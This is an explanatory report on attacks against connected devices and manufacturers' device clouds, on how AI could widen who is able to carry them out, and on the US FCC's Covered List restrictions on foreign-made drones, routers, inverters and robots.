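# AI-enabled attacks on cloud services and connected devices, and the restrictions on foreign-made hardware

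## Connected devices, botnets and the use of AI in attacks

A connected device, also called an Internet of Things (IoT) device, is any consumer or industrial product that sends or receives data over a network. The term covers home routers (which pass data between a home or office and the internet), security cameras, television boxes and robot vacuums. It also covers inverters, which convert direct current from solar panels or batteries to the alternating current used by the grid, and programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and factory machinery. Criminals, pranksters and states have all hijacked such devices, and governments disagree about the remedy. Some policymakers want to keep out all foreign-made devices. Others would restrict only particular suppliers, or would apply the same security rules to every device regardless of origin.

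### How many there are, and why so many are weak

About 21 billion connected devices were active at the end of 2025, according to *Global IoT connections will grow from 21 billion in 2025* (2026), a yearly count by the market researcher Transforma Insights. A rival firm, IoT Analytics, counted 21.1 billion. Consumer products account for almost 60% of the first total and 55% of the second. Both firms sell forecasts, and their totals include many devices that raise little concern, such as electronic shelf labels in shops. Neither total measures how many devices an outsider could break into. Transforma also reports that makers shipped about 5 billion units in 2025, roughly a quarter of the number in use, so a rule that applies only to new sales will take years to reach most devices.

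In *Cyber Security in IoT/IIoT and AI Integration*, a primer for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Ben Khelifa (2026) explains that many devices ship with a default password that their owners rarely change, and that many have no provision for regular security updates. Industrial equipment is often no better, even though a fault there can stop a plant or hurt someone. Much American infrastructure still runs on old technology designed with little thought to security, according to *The Iranian Cyber Threat to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

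Even when a maker publishes updates to a device's firmware, the software built into it, somebody has to install them, and people treat a router or a camera as something to set up once and forget. After a device's end of life, the maker issues no more security fixes, but the device still works, so the owner has no obvious reason to throw it away. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Proxy Services Exploiting End of Life Routers* (2025) warns that routers from 2010 or earlier have probably reached this point. The bureau lists overheating, connection trouble and settings the owner does not recognize as signs of infection, but most people would attribute the first two to the router's age.

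Attackers try to exploit both old and new flaws in connected devices. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* that the security company Zscaler blocked more than 7.4 million malware transactions involving connected devices between September 2025 and August 2026. Routers and cameras drew more than 93% of the attacks aimed at specific devices. The oldest flaw that attackers tried was a 13-year-old one in Linksys routers. They also began using a weakness in one maker's internet phones soon after a public demonstration of it appeared.

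These numbers count blocked attempts against one company's customers, not infections. Zscaler's researchers thought the Linksys traffic was probably scanning for equipment that might still be vulnerable. A single campaign can also distort the totals. Germany overtook the United States as the top target largely because one group repeatedly attacked one German chemical manufacturer. The data therefore show reasonably well what attackers try, but they are a poor guide to how many devices attackers end up controlling.

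### Four uses of a hijacked device

Among attacks that use hijacked devices, flooding has the longest public record. An operator collects the devices into a botnet, a set that one person or group controls, and directs all of them to send traffic to one target until it can no longer serve its users. This is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. Each device sends little of the traffic, so its owner may notice nothing. Botnets of home equipment still produce very large attacks, including one on Microsoft's Azure cloud in October 2025 that ITPro's *2026 in IoT attacks* (2026) describes as record-breaking.

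A hijacked device can also serve as a relay in a proxy network, passing on other people's traffic so that it seems to come from an ordinary home. If a thief visits a website this way, the site records the router owner's IP address instead of the thief's. There is a large commercial market in such addresses. Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers cybercrime, reports in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) that "residential proxy" services rent out home connections, and that the traffic through them includes account takeovers, advertising fraud and mass copying of web content for AI projects. Spies want the same cover, and US agencies have accused Chinese state groups of using hijacked routers to get it. Relaying can go on for years because the owner loses nothing noticeable.

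The third use is to reach other devices on the same network. A television box or camera usually shares a network with the household's laptops or the company's servers, and an intruder who controls it can try to move on to them. The Kimwolf botnet shows how relaying traffic can lead to this kind of intrusion. Krebs reports that it infected millions of Android television boxes because weaknesses in residential proxy services, which rent out household connections as relays, let its operators reach other devices on the box owners' local networks.

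Some connected devices also control physical equipment, so an attacker who takes one over can turn that equipment on or off. In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) updated a joint warning about Iranian-affiliated attackers who had disrupted programmable logic controllers at American water, energy and local government sites, interrupting operations and causing financial losses. The agencies did not confirm the number of victims, and CSIS notes that the group thought to be responsible has a history of exaggerating its successes. CSIS also judged that the attacks were probably not especially sophisticated, since basic weaknesses in the equipment were enough to make them possible.

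An attacker may gain access in peacetime and keep it to cause disruption later, a practice known as pre-positioning. CSIS interprets the Iranian campaign partly as an example of this, in which the attackers used access that in some cases dated back to January 2025. Defenders find pre-positioning hard to judge because it may cause no visible damage for months or years, and the same access would also be useful for ordinary espionage. Solar inverters are a particular concern because large numbers of them feed the same grid.

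### Mirai and the attack on Dyn

Mirai, the botnet that made this problem a public issue, appeared in August 2016. It was a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one machine to the next. *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, by Bursztein, reports that it infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day. Bursztein, then at Google, belonged to the team behind the main academic study of the botnet. That study, *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017), followed Mirai for seven months and measured a peak of about 600,000 infections. Most of the devices the team could identify were routers and cameras. The first version got into them using only well-known factory passwords, and the researchers concluded that novice methods could capture enough cheap devices to threaten even some of the best-defended targets.

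Krebs's own website was an early target. The attack was so heavy that Akamai, the company protecting the site, had to withdraw its support. Mirai's author then published the code, and other groups ran their own versions. Bursztein's team found 33 clusters of control servers with no shared infrastructure, though some of them probably had the same operators.

One of these offshoots caused the most famous outage when it attacked Dyn on October 21, 2016. Dyn ran part of the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. For several hours, Twitter, Amazon, PayPal, Netflix and other sites were unreachable or only intermittently reachable because users' computers could not look up their addresses, even though the sites' own servers had not failed. Dyn estimated that possibly 100,000 devices took part. People often cite a figure of 600,000 for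 this attack, but that was Mirai's peak size, which it reached the following month.

The attackers aimed to knock Sony's PlayStation gaming network offline, and one of them, a juvenile, later pleaded guilty, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Individual Pleads Guilty to Participating in Internet-of-Things Cyberattack in 2016*. Sony estimated its loss at about $2.7 million in net revenue. Bursztein calls the other affected sites collateral damage in a war between gamers.

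Other operators had different motives. One confessed that a Liberian internet provider had paid him $10,000 to attack its competitors. His version of Mirai also took about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom routers offline in November 2016. He said at his trial that he had not meant to do this. He had wanted to add the routers to his botnet quietly, but his software was faulty. The case suggests that the size of the damage can be a poor guide to an attacker's intentions.

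Mirai's creators also pleaded guilty, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases*. Pogorelec reports that ten years on, Mirai still accounted for 92.9% of the unique malware payloads in Zscaler's data.

### The maker's cloud

Mirai's operators had to capture devices one at a time, though software automated the work. An attacker can also reach large numbers of devices through their manufacturer. Most cameras, vacuums and inverters with a phone app depend on a device cloud, the servers through which the maker updates, monitors and controls its products. Each device keeps a connection open to those servers. Commands from the owner's app generally pass through them before reaching the device, even if the phone and device are in the same room. New firmware also arrives through those servers.

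The maker's remote connection to its devices is convenient, and it is nearly indispensable for security updates. One of Bursztein's main recommendations after Mirai was mandatory automatic patching, on the grounds that people do not patch such devices by hand. But the same connection lets the maker alter every device of a model overnight, at any time. Anyone who breaks into the maker's servers, or has the legal authority to give the maker orders, can do the same.

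In early 2026, a software engineer named Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new robot vacuum, made by the Chinese company DJI, with a game controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers and accidentally found that they accepted him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, with access to their live camera feeds (Lichtenberg, 2026). The OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026) traces the exposure to faulty authentication, which DJI has since fixed. A manufacturer in any country could make that mistake. However, the vacuums can't work as sold unless that degree of access exists somewhere, and people who worry about Chinese hardware worry about who holds it during normal operation.

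The maker of the television boxes seems to have compromised them itself. Google announced in November 2026 that it and its partners had dismantled a botnet of more than 1.3 million boxes that came with malicious software. According to Krebs, Google's investigators concluded that a Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong Technology, was responsible and had sold criminals access to the boxes. Choosing a strong password and installing every update would not have protected a buyer. Certification did not help either, because Videostrong found a way around the security tests that Google requires makers of Android devices to pass.

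Google's account suggests that the motive was profit and does not describe any state direction. The central control was also a weakness, because Google could disrupt the whole botnet by taking legal action against the domains and servers that ran it.

### What AI changes in the vocabulary

In an AI-assisted attack, people direct the work and use AI for parts of it, such as writing code or sorting stolen data. In an AI-run attack, AI agents carry out most of the steps with little human direction. The amount of human direction varies, so there is no sharp line between the two, and an investigator who sees only the victim's side may be unable to tell how much people directed the attack.

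An attack can be automated without using AI. Mirai, for example, spread to hundreds of thousands of devices without a person choosing each one, but it only repeated a fixed routine and moved on when the routine failed. An AI agent can examine an unfamiliar device, try something, and choose a different next step based on the result, work that used to require a skilled person.

Azdoufal used an AI assistant, but his project was not an attack. It is weak evidence of what AI lets novices do, since he was already a software engineer and the decisive error was DJI's. Still, he had set out to play with a vacuum cleaner, and the assistant helped him through the part of the task that most owners would never have attempted. CSIS expects the weakness of American infrastructure to become more serious if hostile states or criminals obtain frontier models such as Anthropic's Mythos, though the attacks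 that prompted its analysis probably needed no such help. AI adds little when a factory password is enough to get into a device, but it could matter much more for devices whose flaws take expertise to find.

The cases so far do not all support the same policy. The television boxes are the strongest reason to care who made a device, and perhaps to keep an official blacklist like the US Federal Communications Commission's Covered List, which names equipment and services judged an unacceptable national security risk. They do not settle whether restrictions should target countries or companies. Mirai is a reason to improve passwords and support devices for longer, and its operators needed no influence over any manufacturer. If AI gives more people the skills of an expert intruder, devices that were safe enough against last decade's attackers may no longer be, wherever they come from. The parties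 to the dispute disagree about whether the danger lies mainly in where a device comes from, how its maker builds and maintains it, or who is now able to attack it.

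## The case for keeping foreign-made devices out

The strictest of the three positions is already US policy for four kinds of device. Between December 2025 and July 2026, a group of security agencies convened by the White House found that foreign-made drones, routers, power inverters and mobile robots each pose an unacceptable risk to the country. Each such finding, called a National Security Determination, obliges the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to add the equipment to its Covered List, which generally bars new models from sale in the United States. The FCC (2026) explains in a fact sheet that it cannot change the list on its own, so the reasoning that matters is the agencies'.

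From 2021 to 2024, every entry on the FCC's list named companies, such as Huawei, Hikvision and Kaspersky. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) was the first notice to list a whole type of product, drones and their critical components, by place of production.

### The argument

The router determination of March 20, 2026, which the FCC (2026) published in full, sets out the argument most plainly. The others follow much the same course:

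1. The American economy and armed forces depend on these devices.
2. Foreign factories make most of them.
3. Whoever makes or updates a device may be able to spy through it, disable it or cut off the supply.
4. Attackers have already used foreign-made devices against American targets.
5. Dependence on foreign production is therefore an unacceptable risk in itself, even if no particular maker has done anything wrong.

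On this view, a country can look for another source of routers without proof of a backdoor and without accusing anyone, just as it can look for a second gas supplier without proof that its neighbor plans to shut a pipeline. Inspection offers limited reassurance, because an inverter that passes every test this year could behave differently after next year's update. If nobody can verify what a device will do later, one of the few ways left to judge it is by who controls its updates.

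In the three determinations from 2026, the agencies name the same two risks, a supply chain vulnerability and a cybersecurity risk. The first rests on the premises about dependence and foreign factories, and on the possibility of a supply cutoff. The second rests on the possibility of spying or sabotage and on the record of past attacks. The two risks need different evidence and different remedies, but the agencies often treat them together. Engadget's *The US is banning foreign-made humanoid robots and power inverters* quotes their warning that manipulation or disruption of the supply of inverters, "or of the inverters themselves", would probably compromise the country's electricity supply.

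### Dependence on foreign factories

Relying on foreign suppliers is a risk even if nobody hacks the devices. The router determination opens with the president's National Security Strategy of November 2025, which says the country "must never be dependent on any outside power for core components" of its defense or economy. The agencies argue that routers are such a component because homes, schools, businesses and emergency services all reach the internet through them. They add that most routers in American homes and businesses come from abroad. Their sources are two news stories about a single brand, TP-Link, but the claim is not controversial.

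The supply argument is strongest for drones, which are both commercial products and potential weapons. In the December 21, 2025 determination, the agencies argue that American industry must be able to meet both peacetime and wartime demand. A war could stop imports just when the armed forces need far more drones, and a motor or battery industry can't be built in a few weeks. This is why the listing includes motors and batteries, even though they could hardly be used for spying by themselves.

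Martin's *Foreign Inverter Ban* (2026) reports the agencies' finding that manufacturers headquartered in the United States accounted for only 7% of US inverter shipments in 2020. The figure is six years old, and it classifies inverters by the location of the manufacturer's headquarters, while the listing applies by place of production. An American company's inverter made in Mexico would count as American in the statistic but foreign under the rule. The statistic would also count an Israeli company's inverter built in Texas as foreign, though the rule might treat it as domestic. Even so, most inverters probably are made abroad. Orrick's *U.S. FCC Bans Import of Foreign-Made Power Inverters* (2026) points out that the FCC itself acknowledges this, and demand for them is growing quickly.

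That acknowledgment also shows why the argument is awkward. Martin remarks that the agencies, "without irony", restricted the supply of inverters to prevent a disruption of that supply. A defender could reply that the restriction works like insurance, with the country accepting higher prices and less choice now so that a foreign government cannot impose a worse shortage later. That reply depends on American factories opening before the shortage does harm.

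The Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security can grant temporary exemptions called Conditional Approvals. Router makers that apply must disclose their owners, a full list of parts and the origin of the firmware, and must name whoever is responsible for software updates. They must also submit a schedule for moving production to the United States and report on it every quarter. They do not have to say whether the router has passed a security test or how long they will go on fixing flaws. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) likewise describes the process for robots as closer to a manufacturing commitment than to a technical audit. If the main worry were hijacked routers, the router application would probably include more questions about security.

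### Access through the device

The cybersecurity risk starts with the maker's device cloud. In the inverter determination, quoted by the FCC (2026) in its July 28 notice, the agencies warn that remote connections could let foreign firms turn off inverters or collect data through them, and could let foreign governments conduct surveillance. They also warn that foreign-made drones could be "disabled at will via software updates" and that someone could commandeer robots remotely. The capability is real, and the International Energy Agency (IEA), which has no part in the American dispute, also describes inverters as control points vulnerable to cyberattack.

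It is much less clear whether any manufacturer or government has used this kind of access, and the agencies' evidence is mostly about other kinds of attack. For routers, they cite Volt, Flax and Salt Typhoon, three hacking campaigns that US agencies attribute to China. They also cite a 2024 warning from the FBI and other agencies about a botnet of hijacked routers, and a Microsoft report from the same year. For more than a year, Microsoft had watched attackers use compromised routers to steal information from its customers, including government agencies, law firms and energy companies in North America and Europe.

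The agencies describe outsiders breaking into the routers in each of these cases, and they describe no manufacturer misusing its own access. They stress that the routers were foreign-made, but so are most routers in the country, so most hijacked ones would be foreign-made even if American ones were just as easy to break into. Only a comparison between the two could show that origin matters, and the determination contains none. The agencies were more cautious about backdoors than the FCC was. They warned of "potential built-in backdoors", but the FCC left out the word "potential" when it quoted the sentence in its notice.

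The evidence on robots comes somewhat closer to implicating the manufacturers. K&L Gates lists three incidents from the determination. One, from early 2026, matches the flaw that Sammy Azdoufal found by accident in DJI's vacuums. Another, from September 2025, reportedly affected robots from the Chinese company Unitree and raised the possibility that one hijacked robot could compromise others nearby. Both were security failures and are not evidence that the manufacturers acted deliberately. The third is an April 2025 report of a backdoor in four-legged robots that gave full remote control and that K&L Gates describes only as "potentially pre-installed". If the manufacturer put it there on purpose, it is the kind of evidence that the argument for keeping foreign-made devices out depends on.

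Supporters of the inverter listing can point to two suspicious cases. In the first, American experts who take grid equipment apart found communication devices not listed in the product documents in some Chinese inverters, according to two unnamed people in a report that TechCentral carried. However, PV Tech's *US government bans foreign-produced inverters* says a Department of Energy investigation early in 2026 found no evidence of malicious communication equipment in Chinese-made inverters. A named agency's investigation deserves more weight than two anonymous sources, although it cannot rule out a harmful update in the future. In the second case, Sandboxx's *America's power grid could be vulnerable to Chinese hijacking, report finds* relays a Reuters account that someone in China remotely disabled an unknown number of inverters in the United States in November 2024. If that account is right,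 remote shutdown has already happened, though the account does not establish a motive.

Some of the evidence in the drone determination has little to do with where drones are made. The agencies quote an executive order on drug cartels that smuggle fentanyl by drone and on unidentified flights over military bases. These problems depend on who flies the drone, and a smuggler could use an American one.

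### What Chinese law requires

A better argument appears in guidance on Chinese-made drones that CISA and the FBI issued in January 2024, which the drone determination cites in a footnote. The guidance relies heavily on Chinese law, mainly the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request this help, and Article 10 allows them to operate abroad as well as at home. Separate regulations from 2021 require makers of network products to report security flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. The Chinese state may therefore learn of a weakness in a router before the router's owners do.

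Together, these rules mean that even an honest Chinese company might have to hand over data or access and might be unable to tell its customers, which makes its reputation less reassuring. The law requires that assistance be lawful, and Article 8 requires intelligence agencies to respect the rights of individuals and organizations. But to rely on those limits, a company would need a court willing to rule against the security services, and there is little reason to expect that in China. The United States and many of its allies can also compel companies to help intelligence agencies, though usually with more outside review.

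A legal power to compel shows what the state could demand, but it is not evidence that any maker of routers or inverters has received such a demand. As evidence of China's intent, supporters cite people such as Mike Rogers, a former director of the National Security Agency, who said in May 2025 that China sees "value in placing at least some elements of our core infrastructure at risk", according to the American Security Project. The Chinese government denies any malicious intent.

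The risk of compelled assistance is probably the best reason to treat origin as a security matter, because better passwords and longer support would not prevent it. This reason applies to Chinese companies and to devices from elsewhere whose firmware or cloud a Chinese company runs. It does not justify keeping out a router from Finland or South Korea without such ties. The router determination does not mention Chinese law, even though most of its evidence concerns Chinese hackers.

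### Why the finding covers every foreign country

The agencies nevertheless apply their finding "regardless of the nationality of the producer". For routers, they define production to include design and development as well as manufacturing and assembly. A router assembled in Vietnam for an American brand therefore counts as foreign, and one built in Texas to a Taiwanese design may too. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* describes the robot listing as formally neutral between countries but "widely understood to target technology produced in China".

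The router determination gives essentially one reason for this breadth, the principle that the country should not depend on any outside power. A supporter could add that a rule covering every foreign product spares officials from tracing who owns what. Bans on named companies can be evaded, because a listed company can sell parts such as chips to an unlisted one, which then sells them under its own brand. K&L Gates reports that in July 2026 the FCC closed this "component part loophole" by refusing to approve new devices that contain certain hardware from listed companies.

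The supply risk supports a restriction this broad better than the cybersecurity risk does. Allies can also impose export controls or suffer earthquakes, and a hostile neighbor could blockade their factories. But a buyer with suppliers in ten friendly countries is hard to cut off, and may be safer than one that relies on a few domestic plants. The router determination does not compare the two. In *The FCC Got the Router Ban Wrong. It Knew Better*, Wallsten (2026) also criticizes the FCC for not publishing a cost-benefit analysis. That omission matters for a finding of "unacceptable" risk, because whether to accept a risk normally depends on what it costs to avoid it.

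Cybersecurity concerns provide very little support for restricting foreign-made devices so broadly. The cited attackers are mostly Chinese, and the flaws they used could exist in any manufacturer's router. Neither fact shows that a router from an allied country is more dangerous than an American one.

The government has since narrowed one of its own findings. On August 19, 2026, less than a month after the inverter listing, the Department of War sent the FCC a second determination. The FCC (2026) published it the next day. The department cleared inverters that cannot connect to the public grid, because a fault in one of them would have only local effects. This brought the rule closer to the danger that was supposed to justify it. (The department also made clear that inverters with wired connections count, so the revision was not purely a relaxation.)

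The same document cleared inverters that qualify for a federal tax credit for domestic manufacturing. The department argued that Congress and the president, by making these inverters eligible for the credit, had decided to treat them as domestic products. That is an odd basis for a security decision, and the department did not report testing the inverters. The tax law does contain a relevant safeguard, since it denies the credit to products made with material assistance from "prohibited foreign entities", a category that depends largely on ties to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Clearance for these inverters therefore now depends partly on a company's ties to an adversary, which is close to the rule that advocates of restricting particular suppliers want.

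### Supporters and their reasons

Two days after the July listings, the FCC released *What They Are Saying* (2026), a collection of about two dozen endorsements. Several endorsers use arguments about adversaries to support a rule that covers all foreigners, without noting the difference. Senator Tom Cotton said that "America can't allow our adversaries to establish a foothold in our homes". Scott Paul, president of the Alliance for American Manufacturing, said that "it makes no sense to depend on a foreign adversary" for technology that runs through people's lives.

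Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued that the FCC was right to act "before these dependencies become deeply embedded in critical infrastructure". The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots* develops the same idea with a comparison to telecoms equipment, which had already spread through American networks by the time the government moved against it. Early action is cheaper because there is less to replace. This is a good argument for restricting humanoid robots, which few people own. It is weaker for robot vacuums, which the listing also covers, and weaker still for routers, because foreign products already dominate that market and a rule about new models leaves existing devices in place.

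Many of the endorsements came from companies that stand to gain. Enphase makes inverters in South Carolina and Texas, and Boston Dynamics sells robots that compete with Chinese ones. Evan Beard, chief executive of the robot maker Standard Bots, openly cited commercial competition, saying that subsidized foreign robots would not be allowed to "unfairly dominate U.S. robotics as they did solar". The Foundation for American Innovation regards the listing as primarily a security measure but adds that it "would be remiss to ignore its force as industrial policy". These motives do not invalidate the security argument, since the agencies themselves reason that building up American manufacturers would remove the supply risk. But they make it harder to tell how much of the listing's breadth comes from fear of sabotage and how much from a wish to protect domestic industry. Either motive could explain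 the inclusion of products from allied countries.

FCC Chairman Brendan Carr, the policy's most visible defender, told a press conference on September 30, 2026 that the Covered List process was "working exceptionally well" (Neenan, 2026, *Carr Defends Covered List Expansions*). A week earlier, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House committee that oversees the FCC had proposed a bill to change that process. *Pallone & Guthrie Introduce Legislation to Improve the Process for Adding Tech* (House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, 2026) nevertheless describes the bill as a way of "streamlining the process for barring malicious foreign tech". Both lawmakers accept that the government should keep some foreign technology out, but they want to change how it decides which.

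### Where AI comes in

AI plays very little part in the case for keeping foreign-made devices out. The router determination does not mention it, and neither do the passages the FCC quotes from the drone, inverter and robot determinations. The definition of a covered robot does include AI, but as part of the product. According to K&L Gates, a robot's AI model is among the software that can bring the robot under the rule.

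Supporters mostly mention AI as something to protect or build. David Feith and Michael Sobolik, senior fellows at the Hudson Institute, told the FCC that the data centers and power grid behind the country's AI expansion should run on trusted equipment. Paul wanted secure supply chains for robotics and AI in the United States. In the endorsements the FCC collected, no one argues that AI makes foreign devices easier to attack. The CSIS warning about frontier models concerns old and poorly secured infrastructure, regardless of who made the equipment.

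A supporter of the restrictions could connect them to AI-enabled attacks. AI strengthens the case for common security rules if it mainly helps outsiders find flaws, but the case against foreign makers if it mainly helps people who already have access. A government that could legally access millions of cameras through their manufacturer once needed a great many analysts to use the footage. With AI it needs far fewer, so the manufacturer's access is more useful to it than when Congress created the Covered List.

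## What the United States rules forbid and allow

The United States restricts foreign-made routers, inverters and robots by combining a law about telecommunications equipment with the FCC's power to approve electronic devices before companies can sell them. No American statute bans these products as such. This combination lets the FCC, a regulator of radio and telephone services, restrict solar inverters and lawn mowers. Because approval comes before sale, the restrictions apply to new models and not to devices that people already own.

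### From a security finding to a sales ban

The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019 obliges the FCC to act on the security agencies' findings. The sales ban follows from the FCC's own rules, according to its fact sheet on routers (FCC, 2026). Once equipment is on the Covered List, the FCC can no longer grant it an equipment authorization, which most electronic devices need before companies may import, market or sell them in the United States.

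The law firm Wiley explains in *Covered List Roundup* that virtually anything that emits radio-frequency energy, even unintentionally, needs FCC authorization. An inverter or a vacuum with a Wi-Fi connection therefore needs authorization.

The FCC publishes listings quickly after it receives a finding. It received the router finding on Friday, March 20, 2026, and published the listing the following Monday. It took one day to list inverters and robots, and those restrictions took effect immediately. The August revision of the inverter entry came from the Department of War alone, so a single department can change what the list covers.

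Anyone who applies for an authorization must certify that the product is not covered. The law firm Cooley (2026) warns that a company that certifies falsely could face legal action and lose authorizations it already holds.

### What the listings leave alone

People can keep using any router they bought lawfully, and shops can keep importing and selling any model that the FCC approved before the listing. Factories abroad can also keep making those models for American buyers, as Wiley points out in *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). A foreign-made router on sale in December 2026 may therefore be legal, but a buyer could not tell from its appearance whether it is.

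The FCC could still withdraw this permission. Wiley notes that the agency has revoked or limited older authorizations, or proposed to, for equipment from Huawei and other named companies and for "military grade" drones. The law firm Pillsbury says the drone proposal would end the import and marketing of models the FCC had already approved. The July listings of inverters and robots included no such step.

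Laboratories and companies that want to test unapproved foreign robots can use limited exceptions in FCC rules, which allow imports of unauthorized devices for purposes such as research. The current limit is 4,000 units, and the FCC has proposed cutting it to 40 for covered equipment.

### From named companies to whole categories

The FCC made the first entries on March 12, 2021, covering five Chinese companies. It listed all telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. For the radio maker Hytera and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the entries apply to equipment only "to the extent it is used" for purposes such as public safety or guarding government buildings and critical infrastructure. The FCC later added the Russian security software firm Kaspersky and several Chinese telephone carriers.

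The FCC added the four categories defined by place of production within about seven months of one another. *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) describes the change as an expansion beyond specific high-risk suppliers. The FCC still lists individual companies by name, and on July 7, 2026, it added the international telecommunications services of Digitalsystem Technology.

| Category | Date listed | Devices covered | What makes a device foreign | Length of an exemption |
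| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drones | December 22, 2025 | Drones and their critical components, except toys | Production abroad, with a temporary exception for products that meet the Buy American standard | Indefinite |
| Routers | March 23, 2026 | Consumer-grade models mainly for homes | Production abroad, which includes design and development | Up to 18 months |
| Inverters | July 28, 2026, revised August 20 | Models that connect to the public grid and can communicate remotely | Failing the Buy American standard, unless the model qualifies for a manufacturing tax credit | Indefinite |
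| Advanced robotic devices | July 28, 2026 | Mobile ground robots over 4.4 pounds with a network connection | Failing the Buy American standard | Indefinite |

A company named on the list faces much stricter limits than one that only makes its products abroad. Huawei and its subsidiaries and affiliates cannot get approval for telecommunications equipment, no matter where they build it. But a Finnish router maker can escape the restriction by moving production to the United States. The FCC also confirmed that the additional rules for named companies, including limits on some of their business with FCC-regulated firms, do not apply to companies covered only because their products fall into a listed category.

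The categories also leave out several kinds of device that attackers commonly hijack. The list that the FCC (2026) published on September 9 had no general entry for foreign-made cameras, television boxes or industrial controllers. A new television box from a Chinese company not named on the list could still receive authorization if it contained no barred parts, whereas a robot lawn mower from Sweden needed an exemption.

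### Routers and the meaning of "produced"

The router definition comes from a report by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and covers consumer-grade networking devices that are mainly for homes and that customers can install themselves. It seems to include routers supplied by internet providers, because the FCC's list of exemptions contains routers made for T-Mobile, AT&T and Verizon.

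Design and development count as part of a router's production, but the security agencies did not explain how much foreign design work makes an American-built router foreign. A company with programmers in both California and Taiwan would have to guess or ask FCC staff for guidance.

For inverters and robots, the agencies instead borrowed the Buy American standard from federal purchasing rules. A product passes, wherever it was designed, if it is made in the United States and domestic components account for more than 65% of the total cost of its components. The threshold rises to 75% for items delivered from 2029.

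These tests can produce opposite results for similar products. A robot designed in Japan can count as American if an American factory builds it mostly from American parts, but a router designed and built the same way might well count as foreign. The router definition does not include the cost of parts, so a router designed and assembled in Ohio from imported chips may be domestic, while an inverter with the same share of imported parts would count as foreign. The FCC has proposed using the Buy American standard for all the categories, which would at least give router makers a numerical threshold.

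### Drones and the first corrections

The drone entry includes drones and their components, as well as communications and video surveillance equipment that Congress singled out in a 2024 defense law. Morrison Foerster reports that observers widely saw the listing as an effort to curtail DJI and other Chinese drone makers.

The entry was too broad at first. About two weeks after the listing, based on a further finding by the Department of War, the FCC removed drones and components that the department had already cleared on its "Blue UAS" list, along with certain products that met the Buy American standard. Both exceptions were due to expire at the start of 2027 but now run until January 1, 2028. The FCC later removed toy drones from the list as well.

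### Why a robot vacuum is an "advanced robotic device"

The name suggests humanoids and mechanical dogs, but the definition has no minimum level of intelligence. A device is covered if it meets all of these conditions:

- It can move, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground.
- It works at a distance from a human operator, following commands or its own sensors.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds, including any docking station.
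- It contains a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its navigation, data collection or remote operation.

A typical robot vacuum meets them easily. It navigates around furniture without its owner present, and ordinary home Wi-Fi is far faster than the minimum. Because the dock counts toward the weight, a light vacuum with a heavy self-emptying station can still be covered. Cooley concluded that the rule appears to apply to many robot vacuums, lawn mowers and delivery robots. The FCC's later decisions support that reading, since the first robots to receive an exemption, on September 9, were four models from Husqvarna, a Swedish company known for robotic mowers.

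Warehouse operators also have to check their equipment, because the FCC updated its guidance in August to say that automated guided vehicles may be covered even if they only follow fixed paths, according to Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). Robot arms fixed in place are exempt, as are medical devices, underwater vehicles, connected cars and vehicles that run only on rails. Drones have a separate entry on the Covered List.

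### The August revision for inverters

The July definition covered equipment that converts between direct and alternating current and contains a component for remote communication or control. Unlike the router entry, it was not limited to household products. Wiley expected it to affect many industries because inverters are common in battery backup systems for everything from houses to data centers.

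The August 20 revision exempted inverters that cannot connect to the public grid. It uses the term "utility-interactive", taken from a safety standard, to distinguish them from inverters that can. Rectifiers, which only convert alternating current to direct current, are also exempt.

The same revision clarified that the rules cover wired connections. The July text mentioned Wi-Fi, cellular, Bluetooth and other "similar" connections, so a company could have concluded that an inverter with only an Ethernet port was exempt. The Department of War said the agencies had always meant to include wired connections, which in its view pose the same risks. This makes sense, since a remote operator can send a command by cable as well as wirelessly.

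Unlike the old wording, the new wording covers an inverter designed to accept a communication component, even if the buyer never installs one. Otherwise a manufacturer could have avoided the restriction by selling the inverter and its network card separately.

Inverters that qualify for the section 45X domestic manufacturing tax credit no longer count as foreign-produced. This change will likely benefit companies that assemble inverters in the United States but use too many foreign parts to reach the 65% threshold.

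### Chips from listed companies

A separate rule restricts parts based on which company made them. Since October 13, 2026, the FCC has refused to authorize certain devices that contain a "logic-bearing" component, broadly a chip that processes data, from a company named on the Covered List. The rule applies regardless of who made the finished device or where, so even an American manufacturer with a factory in Texas has to check its chips. An earlier rule from October 2025 applied only to modular transmitters, the ready-made radio units that many manufacturers build into their products.

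The restriction applies to a finished device only if the chip's maker could not get approval for that kind of device itself. Huawei cannot get approval for telecommunications equipment, so a Huawei chip disqualifies any other company's telecommunications equipment. Similarly, a Hikvision chip disqualifies certain video surveillance equipment.

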